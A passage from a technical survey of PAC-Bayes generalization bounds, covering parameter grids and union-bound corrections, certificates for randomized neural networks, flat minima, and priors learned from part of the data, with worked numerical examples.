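e^β = p(1-q)/(q(1-p)).

At this β, the expression 1 - p + p e^(-β) simplifies to (1-p)/(1-q). Substituting it into G_β gives

q ln(q/p) + (1-q) ln((1-q)/(1-p)) = kl(q||p).

The binary kl is therefore the largest of the functions G_β. Requiring G_β(q, p) ≤ A for every β is the same as requiring kl(q||p) ≤ A, so the lowest Catoni bound equals the kl inversion with budget A = (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m. This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the ln ξ(m) term. In the running example it is 8.15%, the value given without justification in the last row of the earlier comparison of corrections. Foong and colleagues, who credit the identity to Germain and colleagues, call this minimization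 over β "illegal". Each β has its own set of samples on which its bound fails, with probability at most δ. A learner who tunes β on the data is exposed to all of these sets, and their combined probability may exceed δ. Langford had asked in 2002 whether some other proof could justify the uncorrected formula.

For a single classifier fixed in advance, β can be optimized without a union bound. The best β depends on the classifier's true error, which is unknown but does not change with the sample, so that β can be treated as fixed before the draw. In Catoni's example, a classifier has a 20% error rate on 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.01, the bound on its true error is 24.02%, attained at mβ = 234, and searching over β does not loosen it. This argument fails for a posterior over many classifiers because no single β is best for all of them.

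The maximum of exp(m × G_β(K/m, p)) over all β, including negative values, is exp(m × kl(K/m||p)). Each of these exponentials has mean 1, and the mean of their maximum is the binomial sum ξ(m). Within this proof, ln ξ(m) is therefore the correction for choosing β after seeing the errors. It is 3.70 nats at m = 1,000.

The alternative is to choose β from a grid. With N equally weighted values, the union bound adds ln N, which is a smaller penalty than ln ξ(m) as long as N is below ξ(m), or at most 40 values for 1,000 examples. A grid of 100 values adds 4.61 nats and gives a bound of 9.15% at best, compared with 8.96% from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

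But 100 values are far more than the learner needs, because the bound is nearly flat around its minimum. A grid of eight values, doubling from 0.125 to 16, has a union-bound penalty of only 2.08 nats. In the running example, the best of these values is 0.5, which gives a certificate of 8.66%. Shifting the grid so that the best β fell midway between two values would still give about 8.8%.

The spacing of the grid matters more as the sample grows. In a related bound, Alquier considers values of the parameter mβ between 1 and m. The union bound adds a penalty of ln m for a grid of all whole numbers, and about ln ln m for a geometric grid, where each value is e times the one before. With 60,000 examples, these penalties are 11.0 and 2.5 nats, while ln ξ(m) is 5.7. Alquier traces the geometric grid to Langford and Caruana's work on small neural networks.

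The choice of weights also affects the certificate. Catoni uses an infinite grid, mβ = α^k for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., with some α > 1 and weights 1/((k+1)(k+2)), which sum to 1. With α = 2, the running example needs k = 9, where mβ = 512. The union bound then adds ln 110 = 4.7 nats, and the certificate is 9.3%. Half of the total weight goes to mβ = 1, where the bound is above 1 for any δ that a learner would use. The eight-value grid does better because it puts no weight there.

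### Bounds that hold for all parameter values at once

A learner who prefers not to design a grid can pay ln ξ(m) once and get every β. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, proved that with probability at least 1-δ, for every posterior Q and every β > 0 simultaneously,

true error of Q ≤ (1 - exp(-β × training error of Q - (KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m))/(1 - e^(-β)).

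Their proof starts from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and applies the change-of-measure inequality to a coin flip, which gives G_β(q, p) ≤ kl(q||p) for every β. Only the PAC-Bayes-kl bound can fail by chance, so the remaining algebra adds no failure probability. The lowest certificate over β equals the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate, which is 8.96% in the running example and is reached at β ≈ 0.63.

The new form is more convenient than kl inversion, which has no closed formula and gives a bound that is not convex in the posterior. The learner can alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current β and improving β, although the new bound isn't convex in β. The 2026 certificates for language-model judges, which classify the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe, use the new bound with 2 + √(2m) as the upper limit on ξ(m). Earlier certificates for compressed language models used Catoni's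 bound with a fixed β.

Since 1 - e^(-x) is at most x, the bound has a simpler relaxation that is linear in both the training error q and the penalty A = (KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ))/m:

true error of Q ≤ (βq + A)/(1 - e^(-β)).

When q = 0, this reduces to A as β grows. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also show that adding a suitable constant term and scaling the coefficients to match the data recovers the PAC-Bayes-kl bound exactly.

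Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, had already found a linear bound that holds for all parameter values. They started from the inequality kl(q||p) ≥ (p-q)²/(2p) for q < p, which turns the PAC-Bayes-kl bound into

p - q ≤ √(2pA).

For any λ > 0, the square root is at most λp/2 + A/λ. Moving the p term to the left and dividing by 1 - λ/2 gives the PAC-Bayes-λ bound: with probability at least 1-δ, for every posterior Q and every λ between 0 and 2,

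true error of Q ≤ q/(1-λ/2) + A/(λ(1-λ/2)).

Thiemann and colleagues use 2√m for the binomial sum in A. Their λ has the same role as β. Because β/(1-e^(-β)) is at most 1/(1-β/2) for β < 2, the PAC-Bayes-λ bound is never lower than the newer linear bound when λ = β. The table gives the certificates for the running example, all computed with 2√m, which makes A = 0.01175.

| Form of the bound | Certificate |
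|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-λ, best λ (0.49) | 9.80% |
| q + A + √(2qA), a further result of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues with no parameter | 9.60% |
| Linear in q and A, best β (0.62) | 9.25% |
| Catoni's form for all β, or kl inversion | 9.06% |

The appeal of the PAC-Bayes-λ bound is that it is easy to minimize. For a fixed λ it is convex in the posterior, and its minimum is the Gibbs posterior that divides a classifier's weight by e^λ for each training error. For a fixed posterior it is convex in λ, and its minimum is at

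λ = 2/(√(2q/A + 1) + 1).

Thiemann and colleagues alternate between these two steps. Neither step can raise the bound, so the procedure converges.

In the variant of the running example where the other 990,000 candidates make 60 errors each, the Gibbs posterior at λ = 0.5 gives the better group a total probability of 60%. The best λ for this posterior is 0.44, and the Gibbs posterior at this λ gives the better group 45%. After a few more rounds, λ settles near 0.415 and the probability near 39%. The bound is then 9.60%, compared with 9.80% for a posterior concentrated on the better group and 9.72% for the prior itself.

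The procedure could in principle stop at a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in λ and Q jointly. Thiemann and colleagues prove that the bound has only one minimum under certain conditions. One condition, for a finite class with equal prior weights, limits the number of mediocre classifiers. For a million candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it allows at most eight classifiers whose training error exceeds the best one's by between 0.2 and 34 percentage points. The variant above has 990,000 such classifiers, so it does not meet the condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, however, and in all of their experiments the bound had a single minimum even where the conditions failed.

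In those experiments, Thiemann and colleagues aimed to replace cross-validation. They trained many weak SVMs, each on a small subsample of the data, measured each one's error on the remaining examples, and weighted the SVMs by minimizing an adapted version of the bound. On several UCI data sets, the weighted SVMs had accuracy comparable to that of a kernel SVM tuned by cross-validation. The method took much less computation when the subsamples were small, because the training time of a kernel SVM grows faster than the square of the number of examples.

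### Losses without an upper limit

The free choice of β depends on the binary kl, and so on losses between 0 and 1. A squared error in predicting a price has no upper limit. For such losses there are bounds of the form

true loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + ((KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m + ψ(t))/t,

where ψ describes how often the loss falls far below its mean, and t is a parameter fixed in advance. The best t depends on the KL divergence, and therefore on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that Hellström and Durisi in 2020 and Guedj and Pujol in 2021 nonetheless substituted the best t afterwards without paying for it. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out the error, and Hellström and Durisi later corrected their result by another route.

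Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues apply the union bound to the KL divergence instead of to t. They round the divergence up to a whole number between 1 and m, since the bound would be useless for a divergence larger than m. For each of these m numbers, the best t is a constant that the learner can fix in advance. The union bound adds ln m nats and the rounding adds at most 1, for a total of at most 7.9 nats with 1,000 examples. Unlike most hand-made grids, the method needs no formula for the best t.

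### The width of the prior

The most common use of a grid in recent certificates is for the width of a normal prior. Suppose that the prior gives each of d weights a normal distribution with variance v around a starting value, and that the posterior is normal with mean w and variances s_i. If w_0 is the vector of starting values, then

KL(Q||P) = ½ ((Σ s_i + |w-w_0|²)/v - d + d ln v - Σ ln s_i).

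The best v is (Σ s_i + |w-w_0|²)/d, the average squared distance of the posterior's weights from their starting values. The learner knows it only after training, and guessing it beforehand is impractical when d is large. The divergence rises by 0.097d if v is twice the best value and by 0.153d if v is half of it. For a network with 471,000 weights, these increases are about 45,000 and 72,000 nats. With 55,000 training examples, either would make the certificate vacuous, whatever the training error.

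Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, follow Langford and Caruana in using a geometric grid,

v = c e^(-j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

with c = 0.1 and b = 100, so that neighbouring variances differ by 1%. The weight of setting j is 6/(π²j²). These weights sum to 1, because the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6. Solving for j gives j = b ln(c/v), and the price is

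ln(1/w_j) = 2 ln(b ln(c/v)) + ln(π²/6).

Dziugaite and Roy start their search at v = e^(-6), where j is about 370 and the union bound penalty is 2 ln 370 + 0.5 = 12.3 nats. The penalty grows slowly along the grid, from 0.5 nats at j = 1 to 14.3 at j = 1,000, and the learner never has to set a smallest width. Equal weights would require one, since they cannot sum to 1 over an infinite list.

The union bound adds 12.3 nats, which is less than 0.3% of the KL divergences for their networks on the true labels (5,144 to 8,558 nats). The same addition would matter more on a small sample. In the running example, it would raise the certificate from 8.96% to 11.2%.

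The fine grid is also worth using. Rounding v to the nearest grid value changes it by at most 0.5%, which adds at most 3 nats for 471,000 weights. With b = 10 instead of 100, the union bound penalty would fall by 2 ln 10 = 4.6 nats, but rounding could add up to 294 nats. The rounding loss grows with the number of weights, while the union bound penalty grows only with the logarithm of b.

During training, Dziugaite and Roy treat v as continuous and include the union-bound penalty for choosing it in the objective. Afterwards they round v up and down to the neighbouring grid values, recompute the KL divergence for each, and keep the lower certificate. The prior's mean needs no grid because they set it to the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data.

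## 2001 to 2025: certificates for randomized neural networks

For linear classifiers and Gaussian processes, both the KL divergence and the randomized classifier's training error have formulas. For a neural network with Gaussian noise on its weights, the KL divergence has a formula but the training error does not. Most modern networks have more weights than training examples, which makes older bounds useless.

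### Bounds that count weights

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the training set is smaller than that, the class may be able to fit any labels, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error on new data. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy illustrate the problem with 55,000 MNIST training images of 784 pixels each. A first layer of 72 hidden units has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights, enough to make the VC bound vacuous. The networks they certified had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

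Training on random labels shows that tighter constants would not fix this kind of bound. Zhang and colleagues had found that ordinary training could drive large networks to almost zero training error even on random labels. In Dziugaite and Roy's version of the experiment, a network with 600 hidden units had a training error of 0.1% on the true labels and 0.7% on random ones, but its test errors were 1.8% and 50.8%. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training error takes almost the same value in both cases, so it has to allow for an error of about 50% even with the true labels.

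Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Dziugaite and Roy tested one based on the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Starting weights of the usual size already made this bound vacuous, so Dziugaite and Roy shrank them by a factor of 400. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalizing the path norm during training helped only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stuck at about 20% or 30%.

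### Langford and Caruana's noisy networks

*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) gave the first useful PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks. It bounded the error of a randomized network, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight for each prediction, instead of the error of the trained network itself. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, with a single variance that they chose from a geometric grid.

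To set the noise, they searched, one weight at a time, for the variance that lowered training accuracy by a fixed amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding all this noise at once lowered accuracy by more than that, so they shrank all the variances by a common factor until the total drop was back to the chosen amount. Weights that hardly affect accuracy get a lot of noise and so contribute little to the KL divergence.

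In "(Not) Bounding the True Error" (2001), Langford and Caruana tested networks with only two hidden units on two problems. They used 100 training examples for a synthetic problem, in which only one of 25 inputs carried information, and 200 for Adult, a data set from the UCI repository. The bound they used for comparison, perhaps the tightest known for ordinary networks, exceeded 100, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The PAC-Bayes bound was two to three orders of magnitude lower and non-vacuous. Adding noise to the weights raised the true error on Adult by about half a percentage point, less than the full point they had allowed on the training data.

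Langford and Caruana also asked whether a learner could use the bound to decide when to stop training. On both problems, the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples. The true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on Adult, so the bound was only a weak guide to when to stop.

### Dziugaite and Roy's method

The weight-by-weight search fails for large networks because almost any single weight can change a lot without affecting the training error. Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound. Hinton and van Camp had minimized a similar sum of training error and KL divergence in 1993, for networks with four hidden units, but did not compute guarantees. According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 results were the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes guarantees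 for deep networks.

The task was a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The networks were fully connected, with one to three hidden layers. The method has five steps.

1. Train the network normally. Dziugaite and Roy ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of the loss on small batches of examples, for 20 passes through the data. They kept a copy w_0 of the random starting weights.

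2. Surround the trained weights with Gaussian noise. The posterior Q has mean w, which starts at the trained weights, and a separate variance s_i for each weight. The prior P has mean w_0 and the same variance v for every weight.

3. Optimize w, the s_i and v together by gradient descent, in order to minimize

   average logistic loss of Q on the training data + √(B/2),

   where B is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, including the penalty for choosing v.

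4. Round v to a value on the grid.

5. Estimate the randomized network's training error and compute the certificate by kl inversion.

The objective in the third step differs from the certificate in two ways that make it easier to optimize. First, it replaces the error count with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(-yf))/ln 2 for a label y of ±1 and a network output f. The error count has no useful gradient because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, while the logistic loss is smooth and never less than the error count. Second, it replaces kl inversion, which is nearly flat when the bound is close to 1, with the square root from Pinsker's inequality. Both changes affect only the search for Q. The final certificate uses the actual errors and the binary kl, so it remains valid even if a poor objective makes it looser.

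The gradient of the average loss over all noisy networks is also impractical to compute exactly, but a random estimate is enough. At each step, the algorithm draws a standard normal number g_i for each weight, runs the network with weights w_i + g_i√s_i, and differentiates the loss with respect to w_i and s_i. On average over the draws, this gives the correct gradient. Dziugaite and Roy took 200,000 such steps for each network trained on true labels.

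### Estimating the training error by sampling

The theorem uses the training error of Q, which is an average over infinitely many noisy networks and has no formula. Researchers therefore estimate it from a sample of networks and bound the sampling error, which adds a second failure probability, δ'.

Draw n networks independently from Q, run each on all m training examples, and let R_n be the average of their training errors. Each network's training error is a number between 0 and 1 whose mean, given Q and the training data, is the training error of Q. The Chernoff bound holds for such numbers as well as for coin flips. So with probability at least 1-δ' over the draw of the networks,

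kl(R_n||training error of Q) ≤ ln(2/δ')/n.

A first kl inversion turns this into an upper limit R⁺ on the training error of Q. A second kl inversion, applied to R⁺ with the PAC-Bayes budget, gives the certificate. R⁺ can safely replace the unknown training error because, for a fixed budget, a higher training error never gives a lower result. The certificate can be false only if at least one of the two bounds fails, which by the union bound has probability at most δ + δ'.

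Suppose a randomized network has the numbers of the running example: m = 1,000, a KL divergence of 4.61, and sampled networks that make 5% errors on average. The total failure probability of 0.05 is split into δ = 0.04 for the PAC-Bayes bound and δ' = 0.01 for the sampling. With n = 1,000 sampled networks, the sampling budget is ln(200)/1000 = 0.0053, and inverting at 5% gives R⁺ = 7.6%. The PAC-Bayes budget is (4.61 + ln(40.3/0.04))/1000 = 0.0115, and inverting at 7.6% gives a certificate of 12.2%.

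| Networks sampled | R⁺ | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| 150,000 | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Training error known exactly | 5.0% | 9.0% |

Sampling more networks requires only computing time, not new training examples. Dziugaite and Roy sampled 150,000 networks and ran them on 55,000 images, which took more than eight billion predictions for each certificate. With δ = 0.025 and δ' = 0.01, their certificates hold with probability at least 96.5% over the draw of both the images and the networks. The sampling correction raised the training error by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

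Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, point out two ways to get this step wrong. One is to count all n × m predictions as independent, when only the n networks are independent. Langford and Caruana had avoided this problem by drawing a new network and a random training example for each evaluation. The other is to reuse networks that helped to choose Q. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, but the sampling bound holds only for a posterior that the learner fixed before drawing the networks. For the same reason, a learner who repeats the sampling and keeps the lowest result needs a further correction.

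Fewer posterior samples can be enough when a certificate is far from vacuous. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) certifies networks that combine the weights of several trained models. With 1,000 posterior samples and the correction for sampling error included, the certificates stayed non-vacuous on all five tasks in that test.

### The 2017 results

The table gives Dziugaite and Roy's results for six networks trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. The values for the randomized networks' training and test errors are upper limits from the first inversion.

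| Hidden layers | Weights | KL(Q\|\|P) | Test error, trained network | Training error, randomized | Test error, randomized | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
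| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The certificate in the first row can be checked by hand. The KL divergence plus about 27 nats for the grid, the sample size and δ comes to 5,171, and dividing by 54,999 gives an upper bound of 0.094 on the binary kl. Inverting the binary kl at a training error of 2.8% gives a certificate of 16.1%, compared with 24.5% from the square-root form. If the KL divergence were zero and the training error the same, the certificate would be about 3.4%, so the KL term accounts for nearly all of the gap between the certificate and the test error.

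Certificates of 16% to 22% are far above the 3% or so that a held-out test set would have guaranteed, and nobody would use them to choose a network. They are interesting because they are valid, use all the training data and lie well below 50%, for networks with 6 to 43 times as many weights as training examples. They also grow slowly with network size: from the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights rises more than sevenfold, but the KL divergence rises by only about half.

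In the random-label row, the network had learned nothing, and the method did not certify it. The square-root term alone was 1.35. The ideal posterior for that problem would have stayed close to the prior, with a training error near 50% and a KL divergence near zero. The optimizer didn't find it, but no posterior could have had a valid certificate much below 50%, except with small probability.

### Flat minima

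The small KL divergences suggest that training ended where the training error stays low even with wide noise on most weights. A weight whose mean hasn't moved from its starting value adds only 0.012 nats if its noise can have 80% of the prior's variance, but 1.8 nats if the noise has to be ten times narrower than the prior. Over 471,000 weights, these add up to about 5,500 and 850,000 nats, and with 55,000 examples only the first total allows a useful certificate. The 5,144 nats in the table average 0.011 per weight, so most of the posterior must be almost as wide as the prior.

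Such a region of weight space is called a flat minimum. Roy (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, describes it as weights whose training error is "insensitive" to large perturbations. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum can be written down with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one. Description length is another way to measure the penalty ln(1/P(c)). The PAC-Bayes theorem connects flatness to error rates. If noise leaves the training error low, the posterior can be wide, which makes the KL divergence small and the certificate low. The flat region must also lie close to the prior's mean, because the KL divergence also depends on the squared distance between the two means.

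Because their optimization moved the means of Q as well as its variances, Dziugaite and Roy checked whether it had stayed in the flat region that SGD had reached. They measured the distance from the mean of Q to the SGD-trained weights, scaled by Q's standard deviations, and compared it with the distances of 10,000 draws from Q. For every network trained on true labels, the trained weights were closer to the mean than all 10,000 draws. For random labels, the optimization had moved the weights a long way.

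This supports their working hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. They leave open whether SGD tends to find such regions in general. The certificate applies to the noisy network, not the trained one.

Flatness also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. A hidden unit with the common ReLU activation outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing those out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but noise of a fixed size now disturbs the output more when added to the outgoing weights and less when added to the incoming ones. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) show the effect on the bound in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, using a network with a single hidden unit. Both weights are 1, the prior is standard normal, and the posterior's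 standard deviations equal the weights, which gives a KL divergence of 1.0. Rescaling the network and its noise by 10 in this way raises the divergence to 99, although the randomized classifier is exactly the same.

### Removing the redundancy

Langford and Caruana had noted that accounting for a network's symmetries, such as reorderings of its hidden units, would tighten their bound. For a prior that treats all orderings alike, Dziugaite and Roy proved that spreading Q evenly over a finite set of equivalent networks never increases the KL divergence and lowers it by at most the logarithm of their number. A network with 600 hidden units has 600! orderings, so the reduction is at most about 3,200 nats. They found no practical way to compute the actual reduction. Instead, they centred the prior on the random starting weights, because these single out one ordering, which training probably preserves.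 This gave much better bounds than a prior centred on zero.

Rouchouse and colleagues dealt with the rescaling symmetry directly. They rescale the hidden units of the prior and the posterior separately and search for the factors that minimize the KL divergence. The certificate remains valid even though the prior's factors are chosen after seeing the data. Each network can be described by quantities that don't change under rescaling, such as the products of weights along paths together with the signs of the weights. The theorem also holds for distributions over these descriptions, and their KL divergence doesn't depend on the scaling factors. This divergence is never larger than the one between the weight distributions, whatever the factors, because applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them. The certificate can therefore use the smallest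 rescaled divergence found.

The divergence between the descriptions themselves has no closed formula, even for Gaussian weights. But finding the best rescaling becomes a convex problem after a change of variables, so an algorithm can find the global minimum. On MNIST networks with 96% to 98% test accuracy, and on a network with 86% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the KL term typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, as expected when the bound grows with the square root of the divergence. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1, though with ten classes a bound must be below 0.9 to show that a network beats random guessing.

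### Optimizing the right bound

The square root in Dziugaite and Roy's objective affects which posterior the optimizer finds. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, showed how to follow the gradient of the certificate itself. The certificate B has no formula, but it satisfies kl(R||B) = A, where R is the training error and A the budget. Differentiating both sides shows how B responds to small changes:

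- raising A by a small amount raises B by 1/D times as much;
- raising R by a small amount raises B by ln(B(1-R)/(R(1-B)))/D times as much,

with D = (1-R)/(1-B) - R/B. Germain and colleagues had used the same idea for linear classifiers in 2009, and their constant C is the logarithm in the second line.

For the 2017 network with 600 hidden units, where R = 0.028 and B = 0.161, removing one percentage point of training error lowers the certificate as much as removing about 1,040 nats of KL divergence. In the square-root form, the same reduction in error is equivalent to removing only about 480 nats. Minimizing the square-root form therefore keeps the classifier too close to the prior and leaves too many training errors.

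A second mismatch is between the training loss and the error rate. Networks usually train on a smooth loss such as the cross-entropy, and García-Pérez and colleagues used a version of it that lies between 0 and 1. In one of their runs, this loss averaged 5.8% on the training data while the error rate was 20.7%. The trade-off depends on the value of R, so an optimizer that uses the loss gets the trade-off wrong for the error rate. They observed that the error rate was roughly a constant multiple of the loss throughout training, so they estimated the multiple during training and used it to correct the gradient. Another option is to multiply the KL term by a constant and tune it. This needs no union bound, because the constant affects only the choice of the posterior.

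They trained a fully connected network with 600 units per hidden layer on the full ten-class MNIST task, starting from a prior with random means. The table gives the certificates for the error rate, with δ = 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 150,000 sampled networks.

| Training objective | Smooth loss | Corrected for the error rate | Corrected, with tuned KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older quadratic form, (√(R+A/2) + √(A/2))² | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
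| R + A + √(2RA) | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Direct gradient of the certificate | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

All three objectives reach the same certificate once the KL weight is tuned, so they differed mainly in how they weighted errors against KL divergence. The direct gradient comes close to this certificate without tuning.

On CIFAR-10, the same approach certified an error of at most 73.8% for a convolutional network with about 10,000 weights and 75.8% for one with 316,000. For a slightly deeper network with 12,000 weights, the direct gradient gave 75.6%, while the other two objectives gave nothing better than guessing. These certificates are non-vacuous, but the randomized networks were wrong more than half the time even on the training data. With larger networks, the optimizer returned the prior, with a KL divergence of zero. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL term,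 which they think grows with the number of weights rather than with the much smaller number of directions that matter. They think it very unlikely that the theory in its current form will explain why deep learning works. The certificates that look best on this data set come from priors trained on part of the data, which they deliberately did not use.

### Predicting the returns of simulated robots

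Most of these certificates concern image classification. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less.

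They trained agents to move simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, in five standard environments. After training, they froze each policy, ran it for 100 episodes, and fitted a randomized network to predict the return from the agent's current state. The loss is the squared prediction error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the certificate's total failure probability is 0.025. The certificate bounds the average error of the return predictions but doesn't bound the chance that the robot falls over.

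The certificates were loosest when the prior was chosen before seeing the data. They were tightest with a recursive scheme that splits the data into six parts and uses the predictor from one stage as the prior for the next. In the Humanoid environment, this scheme needed about half as much data as the simpler bounds to come equally close to the test error. Tasdighi and colleagues also compared the certificates with errors on 100 fresh episodes. For the better-trained policies, the correlation between certificates and errors exceeded 0.9 in almost all environments. In the Hopper environment, where correlations were weakest, the recursive scheme raised the correlation from 0.4 to 0.65.

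The certificate's weak point is that the theorem assumes independent examples, while successive states of a walking robot are strongly related. Tasdighi and colleagues thin out the data to reduce the dependence, but some remains because states from the same episode share many of the same chance events. The accuracy of the stated failure probability therefore depends on how close the thinned data are to independent. Treating each of the 100 episodes as a single example would be stricter, but it would make the correction terms much larger. The experiments also cover only one learning algorithm and one physics simulator, and the policies stayed frozen. Certifying a robot that keeps learning while it moves would need a bound for data that the policy itself changes.

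## 2007 to 2025: priors learned from part of the data

A prior centred on random weights is chosen without knowing where training will end. Rivasplata and colleagues call such a prior a "wild guess", and its distance from the posterior accounts for most of the looseness in the neural-network certificates so far. But the prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the certificate. Training the prior on some of the examples and computing the certificate on the rest has tightened certificates more than any other technique.

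### What the split gains and loses

Divide the m training examples into m_0 for the prior and m_1 = m - m_0 for the certificate. Train P on the first part and choose Q with the help of all m. The theorem then applies to the second part alone. With probability at least 1-δ, every posterior Q satisfies, in the form given by *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021),

kl(error of Q on the m_1 examples||true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m_1/δ))/m_1.

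Learning the prior from part of the data reduces the KL divergence but leaves fewer examples in the bound's denominator. The posterior Q may still depend on all the data because the theorem holds for all posteriors at once.

Setting aside half of the examples to learn the prior tightens the certificate only if the numerator falls by more than half. That can't happen in the running example, where the KL divergence is only 4.6 of the 11.3 nats. Even a perfect prior would leave 6.35 nats to divide by 500, and the certificate would rise from 8.96% to 9.25%. In Dziugaite and Roy's network with 600 hidden units, by contrast, nearly all of the 5,171 nats are KL divergence. If a prior trained on half of the images cut the divergence to 100 nats and the training error stayed at 2.8%, the certificate would fall from 16.1% to 4.5%.

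The best split depends on how fast the divergence shrinks as the prior sees more data. As a rough model, suppose that training sets each of d weights to the average over the examples of some quantity with variance s². Let Q be normal around the averages over all m examples, with variance s²/m, and let P be normal around the averages over the first m_0, with variance s²/m_0. The squared distance between their centres averages s²/m_0 - s²/m per weight, which gives an average KL divergence of (d/2) ln(m/m_0). The table uses this value for d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, with an error of 5% on the certifying examples and δ = 0.05.

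| Examples for the prior | Certifying examples | KL(Q\|\|P) | Budget for the binary kl | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 2,303 | 0.233 | 32.7% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,151 | 0.129 | 23.5% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 347 | 0.071 | 17.4% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 0.059 | 16.1% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 5 | 0.106 | 21.3% |

The KL divergence per certifying example keeps falling towards d/(2m) = 0.05, but the correction for δ and the binomial sum grows from 0.0008 to 0.056 per example and dominates at the bottom of the table.

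### Support vector machines

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed the split in 2007, in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*. With Gaussian noise around a linear classifier, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the centres of the prior and the posterior, so a prior that points in roughly the right direction can make it much smaller. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples with margin 0.3, the posterior sat at distance 9 from the origin and the divergence was 40.5. If the learner trains on 500 of those examples, centres the prior at distance 9 along the direction it finds, and then chooses a posterior at the same distance but 20 degrees away, the divergence is 4.9. The certificate falls from 5.9% to 3.4%, even though it is computed on only the other 500 examples.

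According to *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Ambroladze and colleagues already found cases where an uninformed prior and the full sample did better than a prior learned from part of the data.

### Priors that use every example

Two papers from 2018 avoided setting data aside at all.

Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, centre the prior on the average of the weights the algorithm would learn over all samples. The learner cannot compute this centre because it depends on the unknown data distribution, but the certificate requires only an upper limit on its distance from the weights actually learned.

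Stability supplies the limit. Suppose that replacing any one example moves the learned weights by at most β. Then, with probability at least 1-δ, they lie within

β√m (1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))

of their average. If prior and posterior both have noise variance σ², the KL divergence is at most the square of this distance divided by 2σ². For an SVM that adds λ|w|²/2 to its average loss, β is at most 2/(λm), so the limit on the divergence shrinks as the sample grows. With m = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.025, it is 1.1 nats for λ = 0.1 and 111 nats for λ = 0.01. A large λ has its own price, because it shortens the weight vector and the same noise then flips more predictions. The 2018 paper describes the result as apparently the first stability-based bound to give non-trivial values.

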